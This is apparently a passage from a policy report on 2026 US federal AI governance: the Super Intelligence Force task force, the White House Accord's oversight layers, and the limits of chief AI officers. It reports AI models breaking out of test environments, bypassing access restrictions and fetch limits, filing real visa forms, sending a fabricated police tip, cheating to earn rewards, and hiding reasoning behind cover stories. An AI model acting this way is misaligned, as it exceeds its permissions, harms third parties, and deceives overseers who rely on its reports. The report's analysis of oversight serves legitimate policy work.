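Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 three days after the order. Besides setting the rules for military and intelligence AI described earlier, it directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include sharing information, joint testing and research, and technical support.

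This work could reduce catastrophic risk even if the agencies never tested a model for dangerous knowledge. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and remove safeguards the developer trained into it. CSET warned that the Chinese government could steal American companies' models and adapt them, and thought that defending weights against a determined state might take years. It had suggested that the NSA and CAISI lead the search for ways to do this.

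The memorandum's requirement that AI be controllable applies to systems that national security agencies adopt. The government can enforce it as a customer by refusing to buy systems that don't meet it. The requirement places no duty on a developer that sells nothing to those agencies or keeps a more capable model for itself.

### The task force under Jay Clayton

The administration's attention broadened in autumn 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into computer systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

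On October 4 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", the task force that Clayton leads as director of national intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names three other leaders:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of OPM

The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

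Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. But its leaders have considerable powers in their own jobs. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, which could matter if a developer made false claims about its safety testing.

At its first official meeting, on October 15, the group adopted a charter, which started its 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027. The group also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, for a report on AI risk. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three areas the report will cover: the defense of computer systems and critical infrastructure, biosecurity (together with "dual-use applications"), and "model control and accountability".

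The request puts loss of control alongside cyber and biological risks, which Executive Order 14409 had not done, but it is still only a request for analysis. Participants didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account obtained by Bloomberg and summarised in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Michael has the more operational job of building a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and other problems. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but announced no new rule setting a reporting deadline or a penalty for missing it.

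Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, were to run a working group on the companies' safety commitments, but Cairncross has since left. In November Clayton was due to take over the cyber office temporarily as well, while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, waited for Senate confirmation, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). GovCIO Media instead described Davies as the acting director. If Clayton holds all three jobs, he would oversee the intelligence agencies, chair the task force and advise the NSA on which models to designate. That might make coordination easier, but each job could be full-time.

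### The White House Accord

The companies had made those commitments on September 29, when Trump and six AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the Commerce Department test its models, isn't among them.

In the accord, the companies agreed to four layers of checks on frontier models:

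1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
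4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Large banks manage financial risk in a similar way, with one group running the controls, others checking them and the board supervising everyone. This arrangement could catch a lot of carelessness, but it is weaker against a danger that the whole company has a commercial reason to accept, because the company hires the auditor and the reports go to its own board.

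The original accord set no dates. On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
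| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These are mostly deadlines for setting up oversight. A company can meet the second one by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The last commitment is weaker still, since companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, published in The Jerusalem Post). The minimum standards are also internal to each company, so two companies could both comply with quite different standards.

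The accord creates no legal duties, though its text leaves room for turning the measures into law or regulation later. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

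Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the arrangement to become more formal. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he predicts that Clayton will encourage the companies to create a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that sets rules for its own industry, usually under some government supervision. As chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Clayton supervised one such body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers.

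Nguyen supports self-regulation, but he doesn't think people will trust six companies to define safety, choose what to measure and judge the results. He wants a national laboratory or similar research center to help set testing priorities, and a government overseer to whom other members could take complaints. He only briefly addresses another limit of the comparison with finance, which is that stockbrokers' self-regulation works partly because a government commission with statutory powers backs it, and Clayton's task force has none. He expects the task force to consider whether it needs such backing.

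### Whether chief AI officers had any part

None of the task force's four named leaders is a chief AI officer. Three come from agencies listed in GovCIO Media's directory of chief AI officers, so Trump could have chosen those officers instead of their superiors. Senior officials were the more natural choice for a group that negotiates with the heads of the world's largest technology companies.

Executive Order 14409 gives chief AI officers no task either. It involves OMB, which writes the officers' rules, only in advising on cybersecurity directives and looking for grant money. CISA helps run the benchmark and the access framework, but the order assigns that work through CISA's director.

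Some officials have broader duties than their title requires. When Treasury announced Paras Malik as its chief super intelligence officer, it gave her a role in strengthening "the resilience of the U.S. financial system", which goes beyond the department's own software. At the Energy Department, the deputy chief AI officer, Helena Fu, also directs the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies. Either might well be consulted about frontier models, but that would be because of their department's wider mission or their other job, since OMB's rules for chief AI officers don't require it.

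The officers' council is another possible channel, because the director of national intelligence has a representative on it. The council could pass on what agencies learn from using frontier models, for example, that an agent ignored its instructions. But it was assigned to coordinate that use, and the task force hasn't announced any role for it.

### Who is responsible for each risk

The table shows the bodies that the 2026 arrangements, or existing testing partnerships, connect with each catastrophic risk from private developers' models.

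| Risk | Body named | Voluntary or binding | Role for chief AI officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | NSA designates models; Treasury, NSA and CISA run the benchmark and early access | Voluntary for developers; CISA's directives bind civilian agencies | None |
| Biological and chemical weapons | CAISI and the national laboratories for testing; the president's science advisers for a report; the six companies for their own controls | Voluntary | None |
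| Nuclear weapons | NNSA, which tests Anthropic's models | Voluntary | None |
| Loss of control | The president's science advisers for a report; Michael for incident reporting; the six companies for their own controls | Voluntary for developers; NSPM-11 binds national security agencies for AI they adopt | None |

Cyber risk is the only frontier model risk with a clear government owner, meaning an official with a continuing duty to assess developers' models for the danger and a decision to make afterwards. That official is the director of the NSA, who assesses only the models that developers submit and decides whether to designate them, not whether to stop their release.

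CAISI can test models for biological and chemical risks and tell a company that its model is dangerous, but Executive Order 14409 doesn't give anyone the job of deciding whether a model's biological knowledge is too great. The science advisers' report may recommend someone for that job. For now, responsibility for these risks falls mainly on the developers.

Nuclear risk is in a slightly better position because the NNSA has rare expertise and an obvious interest in the subject. Still, neither the accord's list of risks nor the cyber benchmark covers it, and the science advisers' report doesn't include it among its three areas, unless "dual-use applications" is meant to cover it. A nuclear weapon also requires materials that are very hard to obtain, so a model's advice is probably less decisive than it would be for a pathogen.

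The task force has asked for analysis of loss of control and wants companies to report incidents, which is more attention than the subject received in June. But none of these arrangements seems to specify which agency would take charge if a model began copying itself across outside networks and its developer couldn't stop it. CSET had proposed the Department of Homeland Security for that role, because it already coordinates emergencies that spread from one sector to another, and warned that the department would first need more people who understand AI.

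## Whether governing AI use also governs catastrophic risk

Chief AI officers have no assigned part in overseeing private developers' frontier models. Someone who knows only that the officers exist could easily conclude otherwise:

1. Every federal agency has an officer who manages AI risk.
2. Catastrophic risk from AI is a kind of AI risk.
3. So the federal government has officers who manage catastrophic risk from AI.

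Both premises sound true, and the conclusion seems to follow from them.

### Two meanings of "AI risk"

The trouble is that "AI risk" changes meaning between the premises. In the first it is shorthand for what OMB calls "risks from the use of AI", in rules that apply only to an agency's own AI. In the second it means any serious harm in which AI plays a part, whoever built or ran the system. Logicians call this equivocation. If the phrase keeps one meaning throughout, one of the premises fails:

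| If "AI risk" means | "Every agency has an officer who manages AI risk" | "Catastrophic risk is a kind of AI risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from an agency's own use of AI | True, apart from vacancies | False for most catastrophic risks |
| Any serious harm involving AI | False | True |

The officers do manage a small part of catastrophic risk, such as the risk from AI that runs a federal dam, which is why the word "most" appears in the table.

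Requiring every agency to have a chief AI officer covers all the agencies, but that doesn't mean it covers every AI risk. Suppose a law required every company to have a fire safety officer. Officers who check the extinguishers and exits in their own buildings aren't managing wildfires, even if a few of those buildings are at the edge of a forest, and appointing more officers wouldn't change that.

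### Whether anyone makes this mistake

There is little direct evidence of what people think chief AI officers are for. Nobody seems to have asked the public or members of Congress, so the next best evidence is how officials and journalists have described the post.

Kamala Harris, then vice president, described the chief AI officer's role accurately when she announced M-24-10 in March 2024. She wanted senior leaders "specifically responsible for overseeing the adoption and use of AI", and said agencies would have to verify that their tools "do not endanger the rights and safety of the American people". Tu (2024), in *US federal agencies now required to have chief AI officer*, reported both remarks and explained that each officer would oversee the AI used by their own agency, so a reader is unlikely to conclude that the officers supervise companies such as OpenAI.

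Other coverage was less precise. Hale's *White House demands all government agencies must appoint an AI officer* called the policy "a major step in the battle to ensure safe AI across the states". It also said the officers would assess AI's effects on safety, security, civil rights and market competition, but did not specify whose AI, which could mislead readers about the policy's scope. However, its later examples, such as letting travellers refuse facial recognition at an airport checkpoint without losing their place in line, all concern agencies' own tools.

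More recently, GovCIO Media put Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force, at the top of its directory of people "in charge of AI", just above the Agriculture Department's chief AI officer. The entries describe quite different jobs, but listing them together makes them look like parts of a single system.

None of these writers claimed that the officers manage catastrophic risk. At most, two of them made it easier for a careless reader to think so. A handful of articles is too few to show how common that belief is.

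The record supports the objection that informed people don't confuse the two kinds of risk. Biden's executive order covered them in separate sections, and in June 2026 the White House gave its frontier model work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The organisations that wrote to OMB about the draft memorandum, including one that worries a great deal about catastrophe, also understood that it was about government use.

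That seems right about specialists, but it is less reassuring about everyone else, because a speaker who isn't confused can still mislead people with a true statement. If a constituent asks a senator what the government is doing about AI risk, the senator could truthfully answer that every agency has an officer who manages it. A constituent who was thinking of engineered pandemics would probably conclude, wrongly, that these officers manage that risk.

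### Chief super intelligence officers

Trump's renaming order of September 29, 2026 probably made such misunderstandings more likely. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that people in the field generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. People who fear that humans will lose control of AI have this kind most in mind. Alexandr Wang of Meta recently wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

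Wang shares the title of chief AI officer with officials who keep lists of their agencies' chatbots. The shared title could already cause confusion before the change.

Under the order, "Super Intelligence" means whatever existing law defines as artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by humans. Trump justified the new name by pointing to the abilities of "today's frontier systems", but the definition also covers an agency's small fraud-detection model. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate.

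Trump doesn't seem to have intended the new name as a statement about safety. He first tried it out at the UN General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", and that the order cites no other consultation.

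The officers' duties stayed the same because the order exempts existing rules, so M-25-21 still applies as written. GovCIO Media lists four people with the new words in their titles, at the Treasury, the Federal Trade Commission, NASA, and Health and Human Services. The Treasury's announcement about Paras Malik described her work as leading the "strategic use of artificial intelligence".

The State Department took the same approach in a cable to staff, which extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but preserved legal language, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). In November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office and gave it a new logo and web address. Existing programmes would "continue uninterrupted",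 according to *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026), which is based on the department's announcement.

The definition might still change. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose legislation defining Super Intelligence, a deadline that Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) calculates as November 28. In early December, Giella still gave the original definition and didn't mention a replacement. If Congress adopted a narrower definition that covered only extremely capable models, the title "chief super intelligence officer" would no longer describe what any of these people do.

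Some politicians still use the older meaning of "superintelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model that "is close to, or has reached, the high bar of super intelligence". Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. The administration's definition would include software that sorts forms at Veterans Affairs, which Sanders clearly does not mean to ban.

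Lieu's remark supports the objection about informed people, since he noticed the ambiguity and rejected it. The "confusion" in Giella's headline is also mostly about vocabulary. The State Department, for instance, describes an initiative on one web page as an effort on Super Intelligence and then as one on AI. Dickey similarly saw a terminology problem for people who run governance programmes. Neither Giella nor Dickey found anyone who thought the new titles came with responsibility for superintelligence.

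### Where the two kinds of risk overlap

A more careful argument is that controlling agencies' use of AI reduces catastrophic risk to some extent. This is harder to dismiss, and parts of it are true.

The government operates systems whose failure could kill many people, including dams and air traffic control. If an agency let an AI system operate one of these, M-25-21's safeguards for high-impact AI would apply. They include testing and monitoring, which are sensible precautions against dangerous failures, whether they come from a bug, an attacker or the model pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

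Governing AI use may cover more of AI's catastrophic risk over time. The General Services Administration plans to adopt AI in three tiers, according to GovCIO Media, starting with "low-risk, high-value" services, then moving to particular programmes, and finally embedding AI in "mission systems and high-impact applications". The agency mostly buys things and manages buildings, so its own mission systems are unlikely to cause a disaster. But if agencies that run dangerous infrastructure follow the same path, more of the harm that AI could do will involve systems that a chief AI officer oversees.

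#### Shared vendors

Agencies may also depend on the same few companies' models. Suppose five agencies build tools on one model, and attackers discover a hidden instruction that makes it ignore its users. The attackers could then disrupt benefits, inspections and tax processing in the same week. Ordinary software has this problem too, but an AI model can be harder to patch because its developer can't always find the part that causes a behaviour.

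It is hard to say how concentrated the agencies' choices are, because nobody seems to have published a count of the models behind their AI uses. The clearest example is the Pentagon, which cut its use of Anthropic's Claude in late February 2026 after a dispute over safety and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The Pentagon wasn't wholly dependent on one frontier developer, but it replaced one member of a small group with another, and systems on classified networks are mostly outside the chief AI officers' rules anyway.

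The rules also handle shared weaknesses poorly. Each agency assesses its own uses, so five agencies could each reasonably accept a small risk of an outage without anyone considering what would happen if all five had outages at the same time. The officers' council could compare the agencies' assessments, but OMB didn't tell it to look for shared weaknesses.

#### Spotting faults

Agencies might also notice problems that a developer missed. Their staff use models for real work, with unusual documents and impatient members of the public, and some faults appear only under those conditions. If a benefits office found that an agent kept marking unfinished tasks as complete, the developer and its other customers would want to know.

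This works best for faults that show up often. Rare ones are much harder to catch, as Anthropic's search for hacking incidents in its own tests shows. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, and found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

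An agency that ran an agent a few thousand times would probably never see anything like this. The true rate in an agency's work is probably even lower, because the four cases came from cybersecurity tests in which Claude was supposed to be hacking. Its usual safeguards were off, and the testers had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Even with its own records, Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case. An agency has only its own logs and may lack the staff to read them.

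A model that conceals what it is doing would be even harder to catch, so an agency that has seen no problems has learned fairly little about the most serious dangers.

### Military use and private use

All of this applies only to the AI that M-25-21 covers, and the government's most dangerous uses may be elsewhere. The Pentagon's renamed office is responsible for getting AI tools to troops quickly and in large numbers. It supports programmes including the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and track targets. Newsroom America reports that Cameron Stanley, who leads the office and is the Pentagon's equivalent of a chief AI officer, described its mission as "decisive military superiority across every domain".

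A targeting error involving Maven could kill a lot of people or widen a war. But Maven is almost certainly a national security system, so M-25-21's minimum practices don't apply to it.

The Pentagon's weapons policy and Trump's June 2026 memorandum still apply to the military uses. Those rules might even be stricter than the civilian ones, but outsiders can't easily tell because much of the work is classified. If the military rules do reduce the risk of a catastrophe, that isn't evidence that the civilian rules do too.

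The bigger limit is that most users of frontier models are private. If an agency decides that a model is too risky for its own work, companies, universities and criminals can still use it. The agency's decision might persuade the developer to fix something, particularly if the agency is a large customer, but most agencies aren't.

Two episodes from autumn 2026 show how much of the danger lies outside agency use.

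### Claude on government websites

On October 9, 2026 Anthropic published a report on things its Claude models had done on outside websites without anyone intending it. Some had happened during tests and some while the company was using Claude for its own work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
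- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using services that shorten web addresses to evade limits on Claude's own tool for fetching pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall "someone matching the description in the area". In other cases, agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August after the practice websites they were supposed to use failed to load, according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026).

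OpenAI had the same problem as Anthropic. The trade publication Nextgov, which published DiMolfetta and Heckman's article, had reported in September that OpenAI agents accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack the Education Department's website.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and Anthropic judged that its October cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. The cases are relevant to catastrophic risk because models did things nobody wanted, sometimes by working around a barrier, which is a mild form of what people mean by losing control of AI.

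The State Department's chief AI officer had no purchase, impact assessment or pilot to review in the visa site case, because the department hadn't used Claude. Anthropic was the user, and the department was an affected party. The department could have made its website better at rejecting automated submissions, but that is ordinary web security, which OMB left to other policies.

The response came from Anthropic and the White House. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports that Anthropic cut off this access. According to Cross, the White House task force demanded that AI companies disclose such behaviour immediately and called this "not optional".

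The case is relevant to the officers' job because agencies use AI agents too, and an agent that works around a restriction for Anthropic might do the same for the Labor Department. For example, an economist there might ask an agent to collect wage data, and the agent might get past another organisation's paywall without telling anyone. The agency would then be the user, and its chief AI officer would be responsible for overseeing how it manages the risk.

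Even then, the main safeguards might not apply, because OMB's test for high-impact AI depends on how the agency uses the output. Collecting wage data for a background report almost certainly wouldn't count as high-impact. Agencies would label tasks like filling in forms and fetching web pages low-risk, but Anthropic's agents misbehaved while doing those tasks. The danger from an agent depends more on which systems it can reach and what it can do there. An agency could add safeguards based on access, and a good chief AI officer might insist on them, but OMB's test doesn't require them.

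### Models that no agency has bought

Agencies were involved in the website cases as victims, but they have no connection to the models that may pose the largest risks.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. Staff were using it and another model, Mythos 5, "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains as part of its normal research.

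In November, more than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In internal tests, these models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources gave two main reasons. First, developers train the models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, including by bypassing safety measures. Second, developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for whoever is checking.

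The sources are anonymous, and some may have been trying to influence a debate inside their own companies. Outsiders can't check the test results. But the models' ability isn't in doubt, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Neither company denied having a safety problem. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said "the hardest safety work is still ahead".

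M-25-21 does not cover a model that no agency has bought. The model is not in any agency's inventory, no official has decided whether it is high-impact, and a chief AI officer would probably learn about it from the news. It could escape onto outside networks or help an employee build a weapon even if every agency complied fully with OMB's rules.

Some of Mills's sources want the companies to keep frontier models for internal use and give outsiders access only through particular products. That would widen the gap between governing AI use and governing AI risk, because agencies would oversee products while the most capable and least restricted models stayed inside the companies. Even an agency that tested a product carefully might learn little about the underlying model.

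Despite this case, governing AI use could do a great deal to prevent a catastrophe if it covered how companies use their own powerful models, such as to write code and do research on better models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility includes "how we use models ourselves". Anthropic did something like this on a small scale when it took its test agents off the live web. Chief AI officers can't control how companies use their own models because their authority covers only what their own agencies use.

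Agency controls can reduce catastrophic risk where a civilian agency puts AI in charge of something dangerous, and perhaps a little where an agency reports a fault to the developer. They seem to make almost no difference to most of the other ways a catastrophe could happen.

### Dismissing harms because they are not catastrophic

The fact that chief AI officers don't manage catastrophic risk doesn't mean they don't matter. The argument that they don't matter would be roughly that the real AI risk is catastrophe, which they don't manage, so they don't manage real AI risk. That argument also switches between two meanings of "AI risk", and the word "real" helps hide the switch. The evidence that people make this mistake is no better than the evidence that they make the opposite one, though it would be a natural mistake for someone who thinks mostly about extinction.

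Federal agencies make decisions about so many people that even a low error rate can do a lot of harm. If a tool wrongly refused 1% of a million disability claims, 10,000 people would lose money they were entitled to, and some would lose their homes while they appealed. The people affected also usually can't go elsewhere. A customer who dislikes a bank's chatbot can change banks, but a veteran can't take a claim for veterans' benefits to another department, and someone an immigration agent misidentifies with a face-matching app can't choose to deal with a different authority.

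Someone could reasonably think that preventing a pandemic matters more than preventing 10,000 wrong refusals, and so put extra money and talent into frontier risks. But that priority doesn't make the refusals acceptable or excuse the agency from fixing them.

Governing AI use and governing catastrophic risk also compete less than they might seem to, because they require different skills. An official who checks whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly probably couldn't test a model for classified knowledge about pathogens, so eliminating the first job wouldn't provide someone qualified for the second. The two do compete for the attention of Congress and for the few technologists willing to work for the government.

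Governing ordinary uses of AI well may also help agencies govern the uses that could cause a catastrophe. An agency that can't tell whether its claims software works, or can't switch it off without stopping payments, isn't ready to give an AI agent control of a dam. Its staff would probably learn how to check that AI systems work and switch them off safely by running safeguards on hundreds of less dangerous ones.

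## Whether the post could be extended to catastrophic risk

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for chief AI officers to manage catastrophic risk from models their agencies don't use. An obscure one could exist, but the better-known plans for managing frontier risks give the job to other bodies. The four options considered here are therefore possibilities, built from existing rules and from ideas proposed for other bodies.

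The bills that would have altered the post wouldn't have extended it to catastrophic risk either. The AI LEAD Act, which expired in January 2025, wouldn't have given the officers any say over frontier models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework. If Congress passes a broad AI law, it could give the officers a new duty, which would last longer than one in an OMB memorandum.

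### A duty to report what agencies see

The simplest extension would be a duty to report. If an agency's staff saw a model do something dangerous, the chief AI officer would have to tell CAISI within a fixed time.

If a Labor Department economist's AI agent got past another organisation's paywall while collecting wage data, the economist would tell the CAIO's office, which would save the agent's logs and record its model version and instructions. CAISI would check whether other agencies had reported anything similar and try to reproduce the behaviour. If it succeeded, it would tell the developer and the other agencies that use the model.

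The hard part is deciding what counts as dangerous. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This would be a structured argument that the model doesn't pose a national security risk, and any event that weakens a claim in it would count as an incident. For example, a developer might claim that someone with technical skills but no cybersecurity training couldn't use its model to find and exploit software flaws. If such a person succeeded, that would be an incident, even if they did no damage.

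This definition usefully catches near misses, but agencies would find it hard to apply, because an agency economist, for example, won't have read the developer's national security case. OMB would need a short list of behaviours that ordinary staff could recognise, such as a model getting around an access restriction or hiding what it had done.

Ortega places the main duty on developers, who would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. A footnote adds that consumers and companies building on a model might also need a way to report incidents, so that the system doesn't miss any. Federal agencies fit both groups because they use models directly and build tools on them.

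OMB could probably create this duty with a memorandum, since it would concern what agencies do about their own AI. But OMB could use only contracts to make developers report, and a general reporting duty for developers would need some other legal authority, most likely a statute.

Agencies might never see anything worth reporting, because serious incidents seem to be very rare, as Anthropic found when it searched its own records.

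Milder misbehaviour, such as getting around a restriction, is a better reason to have the reporting duty. If the same workaround appeared at six agencies, it would be a pattern even if it looked like a glitch at each one, and no official currently has the job of noticing it. Reporting would require few resources, but it wouldn't help much with a model that conceals its behaviour well.

### Terms in AI contracts

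Agencies could also use their buying power. M-24-10 encouraged them to ask for the results of red-teaming for discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe or deceptive outputs, but even this recommendation didn't specifically mention weapons or cyberattacks.

OMB went further in September 2024 with M-24-18, a separate memorandum on buying AI. The law firm Wiley told contractors in *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition Will Impact Government Contractors* (2024) that vendors of rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI would have to disclose serious incidents and malfunctions within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, or within another period suited to its severity.

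M-24-18 lasted about six months. OMB replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-22, the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The new memorandum has no 72-hour rule and no clause on red-teaming or foundation models. It does keep fairly strong terms on testing:

- The agency must be able to monitor the system's performance and risks regularly, for example every quarter.
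- When it runs an independent evaluation, it must use its own test data, which the vendor shouldn't be able to see.
- The vendor must allow enough access and time for the evaluation, or do the testing itself under close monitoring.
- The contract must describe the vendor's own testing procedures.

OMB also encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short.

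These terms mostly concern whether a product works. An agency could meet all of them by showing that a claims tool reads claims accurately, without asking whether the underlying model could help somebody make a pathogen. M-25-22 also excludes national security systems, the intelligence agencies, AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative, and common commercial products with embedded AI. The last exclusion covers a word processor even if a frontier model writes its text suggestions.

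Later purchasing rules don't seem to have filled the gap. The General Services Administration drafted an AI clause on data rights and safeguards for its Schedule contracts, which many agencies buy through. But its advance notice of the June 2026 update to those contracts didn't list the clause, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

To use contracts against catastrophic risk, OMB would have to restore both of the lost terms and widen them. The terms would require developers to hand over the results of tests for weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks, and to report any serious incident involving the model, even outside the agency's own product. The CAIO would check that the contract contained the terms and send the test results to CAISI. OMB would also need to change the wording in M-25-22 that protects an agency's right to disclose a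 vendor's test results "internally", because a vendor could argue that this doesn't include sending them to another department.

OMB could make these changes by memorandum because Congress has told it to ensure that AI contracts protect against misuse. That part of the law expires in December 2027, so a lasting rule might need a new statute or a change to the government's general purchasing regulations.

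#### How much leverage the government has

Purchasing terms work only if the developer wants the contract. A company that dislikes the terms can sell to other customers instead, so the terms have more influence over companies that get more of their income from the government.

The fullest count of federal AI spending comes from Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*. They searched for new contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 that mention AI in their descriptions, and found that agencies had committed to pay $7.2 billion, or about $2.9 billion a year.

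They correctly report that obligations rose 966% from their previous count of $675 million. But in a later article, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Denford and colleagues give the same percentage with a starting point of $355 million, which would make the increase 1,928%. An earlier Brookings report shows that the $355 million was the potential value of contracts in the first count, meaning the most that agencies could end up paying.

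Potential value rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion, an increase of 1,896%, while the scholars report 1,912%. The difference is due to rounding, since the unrounded starting figure was $4.561 billion. The discrepancy is larger for the Defense Department. Its potential value rose from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion, an increase of about 2,009%, but the scholars report 1,605%.

The two totals also cover different periods, about 20 months for the $675 million and about 30 for the $7.2 billion. Yearly obligations therefore grew roughly sevenfold, from about $405 million to $2.9 billion, which is still very fast, while the total grew nearly elevenfold.

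None of these errors affects the estimate of leverage, which depends only on the $7.2 billion. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, which is roughly right for the largest developers in late 2026. The table shows what share of that revenue the government would provide if all federal AI spending went to that developer. The second and third rows instead use GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, which counted $4.0 billion of defense spending and $1.6 billion of civilian spending over three years.

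| Spending counted | Average per year | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies, Denford and colleagues | $2.9 billion | 5.8% |
| All agencies, GovWin IQ | $1.9 billion | 3.7% |
| Civilian agencies, GovWin IQ | $530 million | 1.1% |
| Civilian agencies, Denford and colleagues | $32 million | 0.06% |

The last row is a rough guess. Denford and colleagues found that Defense had 98.9% of the potential value of AI contracts, and the $32 million is based on the assumption that civilian agencies' share of actual obligations was also 1.1%. The two civilian figures are so far apart that they must measure different things, probably partly because many contracts for AI don't use the term in their descriptions.

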